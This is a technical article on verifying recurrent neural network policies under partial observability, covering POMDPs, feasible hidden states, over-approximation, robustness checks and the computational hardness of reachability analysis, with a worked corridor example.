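# Verifying Recurrent Policies under Partial Observability: Reachable Hidden States and the Precision of Over-Approximation

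## What a policy with memory is, and what it means to verify one

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose them, and in modern systems this is usually a neural network. Many policies have to work with sensors that show only part of the world. For example, a robot in an office building may see the corridor in front of it but not its position on the floor plan. Designers often give such a policy memory by using a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next. Verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a policy never does certain bad things. Memory makes this much harder because the policy's next action depends on the numbers in its memory as well as its current observation, and it is difficult to work out which values those numbers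 can take.

### Acting on partial observations

The standard model of the situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six parts:

- a set $S$ of states of the world
- a set $A$ of actions
- transition probabilities $T(s, a, s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$
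- a reward $R(s, a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$
- a set $\Omega$ of observations
- observation probabilities $O(s', a, o)$, the chance of observing $o$ when action $a$ has just led to state $s'$

The model also includes a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent sees only the observations, not the state.

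A single observation may not identify the state, either because several states produce the same reading or because the sensor is noisy. In Kaelbling and colleagues' example, noise sometimes makes a T-junction look like an L-junction. An agent that reacts only to its latest observation must act the same way in all places that look alike, even where they require different actions.

Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, uses a small example from earlier work by Singh and colleagues that shows how much reward an agent can lose by acting without memory. The world has two states that look identical, and the agent has two actions. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and gives a reward of $r$, while the other leaves it in place and gives a reward of $-r$. The good action in one state is the bad action in the other. Each step of delay multiplies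 a reward by $\gamma$. With $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that could see the state would collect $r/(1-\gamma) = 10$ in total. An agent without memory that always takes the same action gets at best $-8$, because it earns 1 on the first step and loses 1 on every step after that. Choosing by coin toss at each step raises the expected total to 0. An agent that uses one bit of memory to store its last action, and alternates between the two actions, gets at least 8.

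In general, the information available to an agent at step $t$ is its history, the sequence $o_1, a_1, o_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t$ of its observations and actions so far. A policy for a POMDP maps histories to actions, or to probabilities of actions.

Histories grow longer with every step, so storing them whole is impractical. When the transition and observation probabilities are known, there is a neat alternative, the belief. This is a probability distribution $b$ over world states, where $b(s)$ is the probability that the world is in state $s$ given the history. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into the new one:

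$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum gives the probability that the action led to each state, multiplying by $O$ gives more weight to states that fit the observation, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, in which the third is the goal and the other three look the same. Moves succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go the opposite way; a move against an end wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of the three ordinary squares. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief over the four squares is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent can now infer that it is probably on the last square, even though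 no observation has distinguished the ordinary squares from one another.

An agent that knows its belief can choose actions as well as one that remembers the full history. But computing the belief requires a model of the world and is generally intractable when the state space is large or continuous. So in practice people tend to let a network learn its own summary of the history.

### Memory as a vector of numbers

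The simplest recurrent network keeps a hidden state $h_t$, a vector of numbers which is the policy's memory, and updates it once per step:

$$h_t = \sigma(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current input, which is the observation and sometimes also the previous action. The matrices $W_h$ and $W_x$ and the vector $b$ (no relation to the belief) hold numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards. The function $\sigma$ acts on each component separately; a common choice is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. An output map then turns the memory into scores:

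$$y_t = W_y h_t + b_y$$

The policy typically computes one score per action, then takes the action with the highest score or draws one at random with probabilities that depend on the scores. Once training is over and the starting memory $h_0$ is fixed, the history determines $h_t$.

Like the belief update, the hidden-state update combines the old summary with the new action and observation to produce a new summary. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks to predict the long-run reward of each action and estimated how much information the hidden states carried about the belief. During training, this information increased for the parts of the world state that mattered to the task and decreased for the rest. Architectures whose hidden states carried more information about the belief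 also earned more reward.

This is of limited help for verification because it is only a statistical tendency. A network may give different hidden states to two histories with the same belief, or lose a fact that will matter only in some rare situation, so a proof has to be about the vector the network actually computes.

The plain update rewrites the whole memory at every step, which makes it hard to learn to keep one fact for a long time. Two widely used designs add gates, which are learned factors between 0 and 1 that control what enters the memory and what stays there. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) stores information in memory cells. Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* describes three gates for these cells: an input gate controls what enters a cell, a forget gate clears the cell when its content is no longer useful, and an output gate controls when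 the content reaches the rest of the network. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has two gates and no separate cell. Its reset gate sets how much of the old memory goes into a proposed new value, and its update gate sets the mix of old memory and proposal that becomes the new memory. Both designs multiply quantities that all depend on the history, so their arithmetic is more complicated than the plain update's.

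Bakker tested the LSTM on a maze that requires memory. A sign at the start of a corridor shows which way to turn at the T-junction at the far end, and nothing in between repeats it. All ten training runs succeeded with corridors of up to 50 steps, and the success rate gradually fell with longer ones. A plain recurrent network succeeded only with much shorter corridors. A run counted as successful if the agent turned the correct way in over 80% of cases while still choosing its actions partly at random. Bakker reports that this corresponded in practice to 100% with the randomness off.

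### What verification asks

Verification differs from testing in that it covers every possible execution of a system, not just those observed in practice. According to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023), a verifier takes a model of the system and a precise specification of what the system must do, then either establishes that every possible execution meets the specification or produces a counterexample, an execution that violates it.

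For a policy with memory, the system is the network and its environment together. At each step the world, in state $s_t$, produces an observation. The network combines this observation with its old memory $h_{t-1}$ to get $h_t$ and chooses an action, which moves the world to $s_{t+1}$. A run is any sequence of such steps that has a positive probability. A safety property marks certain world states as unsafe, such as those in which the robot has hit something, and requires that no run ever enters them. A policy violates the property even if only one run in a billion ends in a collision.

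One can require this over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, or for all time. Many tools check less than either. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise from multi-step verification. Step-wise verification takes the network on its own, fixes a set of inputs, and checks whether any of them leads to a forbidden action. Multi-step verification follows the policy and environment together over time. The difference matters because a policy can pass the check at every step and still fail because small errors add up. The survey's table of existing methods classes only three as multi-step, and none of them handles recurrent networks.

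Even a question about one step of a recurrent policy involves the past. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) fixes the current observation $o$ and defines a score $f(h, o)$ that is positive exactly when the policy avoids the undesired action. A violation exists if $f(h, o) \le 0$ for some feasible hidden state $h$, meaning one that a real interaction of this policy with its environment produces. Checking this condition requires knowing which $h$ are feasible, which is a large part of why recurrent policies are hard to check against safety constraints. *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu) notes this difficulty, and also that recurrent networks make effective policies for POMDPs.

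A verification method is sound if its answer "safe" is never wrong about the model it analyses. It is complete if, given enough time, it always settles the question. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes this as producing a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. A sound but incomplete method sometimes has to answer "unknown".

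An "unknown" result usually comes from over-approximation. Computing the exact set of values or states that can occur often takes too much computation, so many methods compute a larger, simpler set that certainly contains it. If the larger set includes nothing unsafe, neither does the true set, and the answer "safe" is sound. If the larger set does include something unsafe, the true set may or may not, so the answer is "unknown". Suppose a score has to stay above 0 and its true values range from 2 to 3. An enclosure from 1 to 4 proves the property, while an enclosure from −1 to 6 is also correct but too wide to prove it. An over-approximation is tight if it adds little to the true set. Looser ones are generally faster to compute, and *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes this trade-off, in which some methods over-approximate for speed and give up completeness.

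### What a proof adds to a good average

Researchers mostly judge policies by average return, the total reward per run averaged over many runs, which can hide a rare failure. In Bakker's maze, the correct turn earns a reward of 4 and the wrong one −0.1. If a policy turns the wrong way once in 10,000 runs, its average reward at the junction is 0.0004 below the perfect score, and a batch of 1,000 test runs has a 90% chance of containing no failure. An evaluator could miss this failure even if the wrong turn led off a cliff. Marzari and Marchesini found similar failures in small grid worlds, where policies that performed well in training still chose actions leading to collisions from some feasible hidden states.

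Failures can also depend on a combination of circumstances that no tester thinks of. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a path planner, a safety system that braked when the car strayed from its path towards an obstacle, and a controller that limited the steering rate at low speed. Each part was simple and did its job, but on a sharp turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit made the car stray, the safety system slowed it down, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit further. The car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection.

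A proof covers every run of the model, which no finite number of tests can do. A search that returns "safe" whenever it finds no violation will pass every safe policy, but it is not sound, because it may also pass unsafe ones.

The proof applies only to the model, so it does not cover anything the true environment can do that the model leaves out. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a sound proof about a network in exact arithmetic also need not hold for the deployed version, whose results depend on rounding and on the order of operations. Finally, a proof of safety does not show that the policy is competent, since an agent can avoid hitting walls by never moving.

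### A corridor with one cue

A simplified variant of Bakker's maze is small enough to work through by hand. An agent drives along a corridor towards a junction. At step 1 it sees a cue, $(1, 0)$ for left or $(0, 1)$ for right. At every later step its input is $(0, 0)$.

The agent's memory has two components, h1 and h2, and starts at $(0, 0)$. Write x1 and x2 for the two components of the current input, and a prime for the value after the update. The memory then changes at each step by

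$$h1' = \mathrm{ReLU}(h1 + x1), \qquad h2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(h2 + x2)$$

This is the plain recurrent update with both matrices equal to the identity and $b = 0$.

At the junction the agent compares the two components:

- if h1 − h2 ≥ 0.5, it turns left
- if h2 − h1 ≥ 0.5, it turns right
- otherwise it drives straight into the wall

The safety property is that the agent never drives into the wall. Equivalently, whenever it reaches the junction, h1 and h2 must differ by at least 0.5.

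## Which hidden states can really occur

Whether the corridor agent hits the wall depends only on its memory when it reaches the junction. If it gets there after three steps, "the memories it might have" could mean at least three different sets. People who discuss recurrent policies often conflate them.

### Free observations and real ones

The largest set is the memory's numerical range, meaning every vector the network's arithmetic could output. The corridor update ends in a ReLU, so its range is all pairs of non-negative numbers. One can find this set without knowing the weights or the environment.

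A smaller set contains the memories that the network reaches when its observations vary freely. Researchers call this open-loop analysis. It starts from $h_0$ and at every step allows any input from a permitted set $X$, whether or not the inputs could occur together. If $u$ is the memory update, so that $h_t = u(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, the open-loop sets are

$$R_0 = \{h_0\}, \qquad R_t = \{u(h, x) : h \in R_{t-1},\ x \in X\}$$

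The corridor has three possible inputs, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so there are 3³ = 27 input sequences of length three. Each cue adds 1 to one component of the memory, so the memory ends as (a, b), where a is the number of left cues and b the number of right cues. The order of the cues doesn't matter. The possible memories are the 10 pairs of whole numbers a, b ≥ 0 with a + b ≤ 3.

The smallest set, the feasible set, comes from closed-loop analysis, in which the environment produces the observations in response to the policy's actions. The corridor shows one cue at step 1 and nothing afterwards, so only two of the 27 sequences can happen. These two sequences produce the memories (1, 0) and (0, 1). In both, the components differ by 1, so the agent always turns and never hits the wall.

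Each of these sets contains the next, so the larger two are over-approximations of the feasible set, and a failure in them may mean nothing. Two of the ten open-loop memories, (0, 0) and (1, 1), send the agent into the wall. To reach (1, 1) the agent would have to see a left cue and a right cue in the same corridor, which six of the 27 sequences contain and no real run does. This is a spurious counterexample, an apparent violation at a state that no real run produces. Computing the open-loop set more precisely would not help, because (1, 1) really does belong to it. (Simplifying the set's shape, for example by drawing a box around it, can add more false alarms on top of this one.)

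The gap can be large in trained policies too. In the smallest grid world that Marzari and Marchesini tested, the memory had four components. There, 23.87% of memory vectors drawn uniformly from the whole range led to an action that causes a collision, compared with 1.44% of feasible memories. The gap was smaller in a grid with four times as many cells, at 21% against about 13%, where they used a learned classifier to classify memories as feasible. So some of the alarms were spurious and some were real, but the proportion of each could not be determined from the whole-range figure alone.

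The feasible set also depends on the policy. A robot that never enters the kitchen never sees it, so no memory of the kitchen is feasible, even though a policy that goes there could produce one. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (2019) similarly distinguishes beliefs that can arise under any actions from those that can arise under one given policy. Retraining a policy can therefore change which memories are feasible, because the weights change and because the agent goes to different places.

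### Why the memory has to stay paired with the world

The memory alone does not determine which memories can come next, because the next observation depends on where the agent is. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give the general result. A memory that the agent updates from its old value, its latest action and the new observation need not be Markov by itself, but the pair of world state and memory is. In the notation used above for POMDPs, the chance of moving from the pair $(s, h)$ to the pair $(s', h')$ under action $a$ is

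$$P(s', h' \mid s, h, a) = \sum_{o} T(s, a, s')\, O(s', a, o)\, \mathbf{1}[h' = u(h, (o, a))]$$

The last factor is 1 if observation $o$ and action $a$ turn $h$ into $h'$, and 0 otherwise. A joint state pairs an environment state with a memory. To find the feasible set, one starts from the joint states that are possible at step 1 and keeps adding every joint state that the policy's own actions can lead to with positive probability. The feasible set consists of the memories that appear in these joint states.

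Control theorists do the same with continuous quantities. In *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021) stack the state of the controlled machine and the controller's hidden state into a single vector. In the matrix that updates this vector, one block describes how the machine's state affects the hidden state through the sensors, and another describes how the hidden state affects the machine through the controls. Their guarantee that the system settles down applies to the whole vector, whereas analysing the network alone would leave out both effects.

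Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, turn the same idea into a procedure for a fixed horizon. For each step they write down three groups of linear constraints, which describe how the world state produces an observation, how the network turns the observations so far into an action, and how that action changes the world. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all of these and also violate the property. Any solution is a complete run, so a memory like (1, 1) in the corridor can never appear. In one of their tests, a recurrent network had to keep a pendulum upright for three steps without letting it lean more than π/70 (about 0.045) radians to the left. The solver found a run that starts perfectly upright, in which the network pushes the same way every time and the pendulum ends 0.046 radians to the left. That is a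 real failure, at least in the piecewise-linear approximation of the pendulum that they analysed. (The network in this test saw the pendulum's angle and speed directly, although the method also allows partial observations.)

Once someone has the feasible memories, it's tempting to drop the world states. This is harmless for the property "never drives into the wall", because the memory at the junction settles it. But consider a stricter property, that the agent turns towards the cue. The corridor has two joint states at the junction:

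- the cue was left and the memory is (1, 0)
- the cue was right and the memory is (0, 1)

The agent turns the correct way for both cues. Suppose a verifier stores the two possible cues in one list and the two feasible memories in another, then checks every combination. One combination pairs the left cue with the memory (0, 1). The agent turns right in that case, so the verifier reports a violation, even though that cue and that memory never occur together.

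Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid this kind of error when they combine sets of hidden states from different steps and layers. Their operation keeps the constraints that link the two sets, so the result is always contained in the set of all combinations. Some closed-loop methods accept a similar error to save computation. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) describes methods that assume the controller could output its most extreme values at every state. In the corridor, such a method would allow both turns after either cue, so even a closed-loop method can lose the link between the agent's action and its situation.

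### A hidden state is not a belief

Beliefs summarise histories too, but a network may give different memories to two histories with the same belief. Working out which beliefs can arise may therefore not be enough to verify a policy.

Suppose, for example, that the sign in the corridor is unreliable and the agent reads it twice before reaching the junction. Left and right are equally likely to begin with, and each reading is independently correct with probability 0.8. The network halves its old memory before adding the new input, so h1′ = ReLU(0.5 h1 + x1), and likewise for h2. If the agent reads "left" and then "right", or "right" and then "left", the readings cancel out and its belief is 50/50. But the first history leaves the memory at (0.5, 1) and the agent turns right, while the second leaves it at (1, 0.5) and the agent turns left. The policy takes different actions at the same belief,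 so a verifier could not determine what it does by listing the possible beliefs.

Sequences of observations that imply different probabilities can also lead to the same hidden state. If the network discarded its old memory completely, "right, left" and "left, left" would both produce the hidden state (1, 0), although the probability that the correct turn is left would be 0.5 after the first sequence and 0.94 after the second.

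A memory that contains the exact belief may also contain other information. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, construct such memories for worlds whose state changes deterministically. The memory holds one number per world state, and the softmax function (exponentiate each number, then divide by the total) turns these into the belief. Adding the same constant to every number leaves the belief unchanged. In the unreliable sign example, this memory would be (−0.69, −0.69) before any reading and (−2.53, −2.53) after one reading of each kind. Both represent a 50/50 belief, but a later layer of the network could respond to them differently.

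Researchers also disagree about whether a good memory should track the belief. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that it needs only the part of the belief that the best action depends on. For the control problems they study, this is the gradient of the value function, which measures how the best achievable future cost changes with the state. But when they trained networks for reward alone on a stabilisation task, most of the hidden states did not encode this gradient beyond what a linear function of the world state already gave. So theories of what a memory should contain are a poor guide to what a particular network has learned.

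### Robustness and safety over feasible memories

People use "verifying a recurrent network" to mean two quite different things. One is checking robustness, which means determining whether the output stays acceptable when every number in a fixed input sequence can vary by up to some small ε. The other is checking feasible memories, which means determining whether any memory that could accompany the current observation leads to a bad action.

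In the corridor, a run with a left cue has inputs (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0). In the worst case, h1 loses ε at each of the three steps while h2 gains ε, so the difference between them falls from 1 to 1 − 6ε. The agent turns left as long as ε is at most 1/12. At ε = 0.1 the robustness check fails, even though an agent with an exact sensor never hits the wall. In a corridor of 50 steps, the largest tolerable ε is 0.005.

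A policy can also be robust but unsafe. Suppose the sign is missing from one corridor in a thousand. The robustness results for the left-cue and right-cue runs still hold, because those runs have not changed. But when there is no sign, the memory stays at (0, 0) and the agent drives into the wall. The sequence with no cue is far outside the small neighbourhoods that the robustness check covered.

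The survey by Marzari and colleagues states the feasible-memory question in a slightly more general form than the condition $f(h, o) \le 0$ given earlier. Here $f(h, o)$ is the policy's whole output, $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of unsafe outputs, and $\mathcal{H}^*$ is the set of feasible hidden states:

$$\text{violation} \iff \exists\, h \in \mathcal{H}^* : f(h, o) \in \mathcal{Y}$$

$\mathcal{H}^*$ should include only the memories the agent can have just before it observes $o$, not every memory it has at some time. For example, the corridor agent has the memory (0, 0) before its first observation, which is always a cue, so a blank never follows (0, 0). A verifier that combined this memory with the blank input at the junction would report a crash, even though that combination never occurs. Marzari and Marchesini deal with this by fixing a world state and considering only the memories the agent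 can have when it arrives there.

According to the survey, most existing methods are "step-wise and memoryless". When they handle a recurrent network, they copy it once per step for a fixed number of steps and check robustness to small changes in the inputs. Only two entries in the survey's table cover recurrent networks: α,β-CROWN, a general-purpose verifier that computes bounds on a network's outputs, and the work of Carr, Jansen and Topcu, which replaces the memory with a finite controller. The survey's description seems right for the common tools, but it has exceptions. Marzari and Marchesini list Akintunde and colleagues' method under robustness, and it does copy the network once per step, but its constraints also include the environment, so it checks closed-loop runs.

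Robustness gets most of the attention because its tools are mature, share a standard input format, and need no model of the environment. Sometimes it is also the right property to verify. The survey gives the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead, where safety means never choosing "forward" despite bounded sensor noise. In the corridor, if the only uncertainty is noise of up to 0.05 in each reading, proving robustness around the two real input sequences proves that the agent never hits the wall. This works because there are only two sequences to check and nothing the agent does before the junction affects what it sees. Most tasks have far too many sequences to check one by one. A small disturbance can also change an action, after which the agent sees something quite different from the sequence that was checked.

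The feasible-memory question is useful because it concerns the failures people care about, those that happen when the agent runs. Answering it raises no alarm for (1, 1) in the original corridor, but does raise one when the sign can be missing. However, this requires knowing, or learning from data, what the environment can do, and the answer is only as good as that knowledge. If a builder put up a second sign pointing the other way, (1, 1) would become feasible and the crash could really happen. An open-loop proof that allowed both cues would have covered this change, but no such proof exists for this policy.

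## Why the reachable hidden states are hard to enumerate

Most policies can't be checked by listing all their feasible memories and testing each one. This works in the original corridor because there are only two. The reasons it usually fails are largely independent of one another. Some come from the environment, some from the network's arithmetic, and one from asking about all time instead of a fixed horizon.

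### Histories multiply

If the agent can receive any of $|\Omega|$ observations at each step, there are $|\Omega|^t$ observation sequences of length $t$. Ten observations over 20 steps give $10^{20}$ sequences. If the policy is deterministic, its actions don't increase this count, because the observations so far determine them.

The actual number is often smaller, because only sequences the environment can produce count. If the environment and the policy are deterministic and the starting state is known, there is only one possible history, however long the run. The number of histories grows when the environment is random, the sensor is noisy or the starting state is uncertain. The unreliable sign from the previous section is correct with probability 0.8, so every sequence of "left" and "right" readings is possible. An agent that reads it 20 times has $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible histories.

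Verification depends on how many different memories these histories produce. The original corridor network only counts cues, so after 20 readings it has one of 21 memories, from (20, 0) to (0, 20). The network that halves its old memory before adding the new input gives each reading a different weight, so each of the more than one million histories produces its own memory. The agent's belief depends only on how many of the 20 readings were "left", so there are 21 possible beliefs. The verifier has to deal with a million memories only because of how this network stores the readings.

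These memories can also form a set that no box or polygon describes exactly. If the halving network receives the three corridor inputs freely, as in open-loop analysis, it has $3^t$ possible memories after $t$ steps. As $t$ grows, they trace out a Sierpinski triangle, a fractal with triangular holes at every scale.

### Each ReLU can split the set

With continuous observations, even a single step allows infinitely many histories, so a verifier has to work with sets of them, such as all readings within 0.05 of some value. This is easy as long as the input to each ReLU stays on one side of zero over the whole set, because the update is then linear, and a linear map turns a polygon, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, into another one.

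The reachable hidden states are hard to enumerate because of unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be negative or positive over the set being analysed. For each unstable ReLU, the verifier has to split the set where the input is zero and follow the two parts separately. With $n$ unstable units at each step, there can be $2^n$ parts after one step and $2^{nt}$ after $t$ steps.

In the original corridor with a left cue and a small error of up to ε in each input number, the component h1 stays near 1, so its ReLU is stable. The component h2 starts at 0, and the error can make its input positive or negative at every step, so its ReLU is always unstable. Every pattern of positive and negative inputs can occur, which gives 8 parts after three steps and about $10^{15}$ after 50. These parts overlap and together form a very simple set, in which h2 ranges from 0 to $t$ε after $t$ steps. But a procedure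 that splits at every unstable unit has to compute all the parts unless it merges them along the way.

The doubling doesn't need new noise at each step either. Consider a network with two memory units:

$$h1' = \mathrm{ReLU}(2h1 - 4h2 + x), \qquad h2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(2h1 - 4h2 + x - 0.5)$$

The agent receives one reading $x$ between 0 and 1 at step 1, and zeros afterwards. After step 1 the memory is $(x, \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5))$. At each later step the network doubles the first entry, $h_1$, if it is at most 0.5, and otherwise replaces it with $2 - 2h_1$. This folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches it back to full length. As a function of the original reading, the memory has 2 linear pieces after step 1, 4 after step 2 and over a million after step 20, but the set of possible memories is the same two line segments at every step.

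The figure of $2^{nt}$ is an upper bound, and real policies can stay far below it. Stable units cause no splits, and having few uncertain quantities also limits the number of pieces. If only two numbers are uncertain, the 16 units of a layer cut the plane along at most 16 lines, which gives at most 137 pieces instead of 65,536.

### Unrolling gives a bigger network and an NP-complete problem

For a fixed horizon, unrolling removes the recurrence. It copies the network once per step and feeds each copy's memory units into the next, producing an ordinary feed-forward network. According to *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020), unrolling a network with $n$ memory units over $t$ steps adds $(t-1)n$ nodes. The network therefore becomes about $t$ times as large.

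That growth is modest, but checking the unrolled network is hard, because deciding whether a feed-forward ReLU network can violate a property made of linear constraints is NP-complete. A proposed violating input can be checked quickly by running the network, but every known algorithm that can always find such an input or rule one out takes exponential time in the worst case. Jacoby and colleagues point out that the worst-case running time is exponential in the number of neurons, and that real applications such as speaker recognition can involve hundreds of steps. Unrolling multiplies the number of neurons, and therefore the exponent, by the number of steps.

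The reason for the hardness is that ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. The 3-SAT problem gives a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false statements with "or", and asks whether all the clauses can be true at once. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$" then becomes

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3\big)$$

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. A network can compute this for every clause and add up the results. Asking whether the sum can reach the number of clauses is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. (Setting every input to 0.5 would satisfy all the clauses at once, so the full proof needs extra units that exclude such in-between values.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

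The theorem is about the worst case. Training doesn't normally produce a network that encodes a hard logic puzzle, so the worst case is a poor guide to how long a particular policy will take to verify.

### An exact method and how far it got

Akintunde and colleagues built an early exact verifier on this plan. They give two ways to unroll the network and prove that both compute exactly what the recurrent network computes on sequences of a given length:

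- "Input on start" multiplies all the observations by the input weights $W_x$ in the first layer. Later layers pass the results along until the step that needs them.
- "Input on demand" passes the raw observations along and multiplies each one by $W_x$ only when its step comes.

Their test network had 2 inputs per step and 16 hidden units, so an observation waiting to be processed takes up 16 numbers in the first design and 2 in the second.

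They then write the unrolled network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input $z$ and output $y$, and $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. A standard encoding adds a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1, and requires

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,\delta, \qquad y \le z - l(1 - \delta)$$

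The constraints force $y = z$ when $\delta = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $\delta = 0$. Each assignment of values to all the $\delta$ variables picks out one linear piece of the network, so the encoding does not reduce the number of pieces. But a solver can often discard large groups of pieces at once, when a bound shows that none of them contains a violation.

Akintunde and colleagues combine these constraints with those for the environment and the property described in the previous section. The encoding loses no information, so the method is sound and complete for a fixed horizon if linear constraints describe the environment exactly. For other environments, a proof applies only to the approximation of the environment.

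In the pendulum test mentioned earlier, the policy could push with a force of 1 in either direction. The pendulum started between 0 and π/64 radians to the right of vertical, with a rightward velocity between 0 and 0.3. The property to verify was that after a given number of steps the pendulum would not lean further left than some limit. Akintunde and colleagues tried four limits, from π/10 to π/70, and horizons of up to eight steps on a laptop processor with 4 GB of memory. The table gives the number of variables in each problem and the solving times for the loosest and tightest limits.

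| Steps | Variables, on start | Variables, on demand | Seconds at π/10, on start | Seconds at π/10, on demand | Seconds at π/70, on start | Seconds at π/70, on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 273 | 0.056 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 736 | 620 | 0.052 | 0.060 | 0.197 | 0.253 |
| 3 | 1,455 | 1,055 | 0.372 | 0.247 | 0.552 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 2.578 | 2.176 | 0.368 | 0.198 |
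| 5 | 3,917 | 2,237 | 20.57 | 10.04 | 0.663 | 0.294 |
| 6 | 5,788 | 3,008 | 73.97 | 13.99 | 23.99 | 0.359 |
| 7 | 8,171 | 3,915 | 54.30 | 31.93 | 207.8 | 0.478 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 693.2 | 0.689 | 243.3 | 0.703 |

At eight steps, the problems had 13,881 constraints with input on start and 6,181 with input on demand. Input on demand was always faster from four steps on, by a factor of about 1,000 at eight steps with the π/10 limit. Akintunde and colleagues write that it was faster in all cases, but their figures include a few exceptions at two and three steps.

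The number of variables grows with the cube of the number of steps, much faster than unrolling requires, because the procedure unrolls the whole past again for every action. Later unrollings have more layers and carry more observations waiting to be processed. Much of this growth looks avoidable. The memory after step 3, for example, is the same vector in every unrolling that includes it, so a single chain of copies would be enough.

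With the π/10 limit, input on demand took 32 seconds at seven steps but only 0.7 seconds at eight, probably because the property no longer holds at eight steps. A solver can stop at the first violation it finds, whereas a proof of safety has to exclude every run. The time also falls with the π/70 limit at three steps, from 0.253 to 0.125 seconds, and Akintunde and colleagues report a violation there. The rise under the π/10 limit from 0.25 seconds at three steps to 32 seconds at seven is therefore a better guide to how proof time grows than the 0.7 seconds at eight. It is a 130-fold increase for a 16-unit network.

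Because the policy saw the pendulum's full state, all of this cost arose in a task that did not even need memory.

### A single step is already hard

Long horizons are not the only source of hardness. Marzari and Marchesini consider one fixed observation $o$ and ask for the volume of the feasible memories that lead to an undesired action:

$$\mathrm{Vol}\,\{h \in \mathcal{H}^* : f(h, o) \le 0\}$$

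They prove that computing this volume is #P-hard. #P is a class of counting problems, such as finding how many true/false assignments satisfy a formula. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a solution exists exactly when the count is above zero.

The proof takes a horizon of one step, fixes the observation, and lets the memory range over the whole box $\mathcal{H}$ of possible values. Under these assumptions $f$ is a feed-forward network with the memory as its input, and earlier work had already shown that measuring the volume of violating inputs for such a network is #P-hard. That work divides the box into $2^n$ equal cells, one for each assignment of $n$ true-or-false variables, and builds a network that flags the cells whose assignments satisfy a given formula. For example, if a formula with two variables has three satisfying assignments, the network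 flags three quarters of the box. Anyone who could measure the flagged volume exactly could therefore count the satisfying assignments.

The hardness in this theorem does not come from recurrence. It would be hard to measure what share of the feasible memories lead to a bad action even if the verifier were given those memories and they formed a perfect box. Marzari and Marchesini conclude that it is infeasible to characterise the feasible histories exactly. That may well be true, but their proof takes the feasible set as given, so it doesn't establish this.

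Using volume here also creates a technical problem. Marzari and Marchesini assume finitely many observations and actions, so a policy that starts from a fixed memory has at most countably many histories, and therefore at most countably many feasible memories. A countable set has volume zero, so the exact answer, taken literally, is always zero. The theorem makes sense only if the box, or some other region with positive volume, replaces the feasible set.

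The difficulty shows up in practice. For comparison, Marzari and Marchesini ran an exact method that used their learned classifier to measure violations. It took 216 seconds for a policy with four memory units and 1,051 seconds for one with eight. With twelve units, it did not finish within 45 minutes. The grid worlds also grew, from 16 cells to 64 and then 256, so the extra units may not account for the whole increase in runtime.

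### With no horizon, no algorithm always works

Exact methods for a fixed horizon may be slow, but they eventually finish. If the property must hold for all time and the network uses exact arithmetic, no algorithm can determine for every network whether the property holds.

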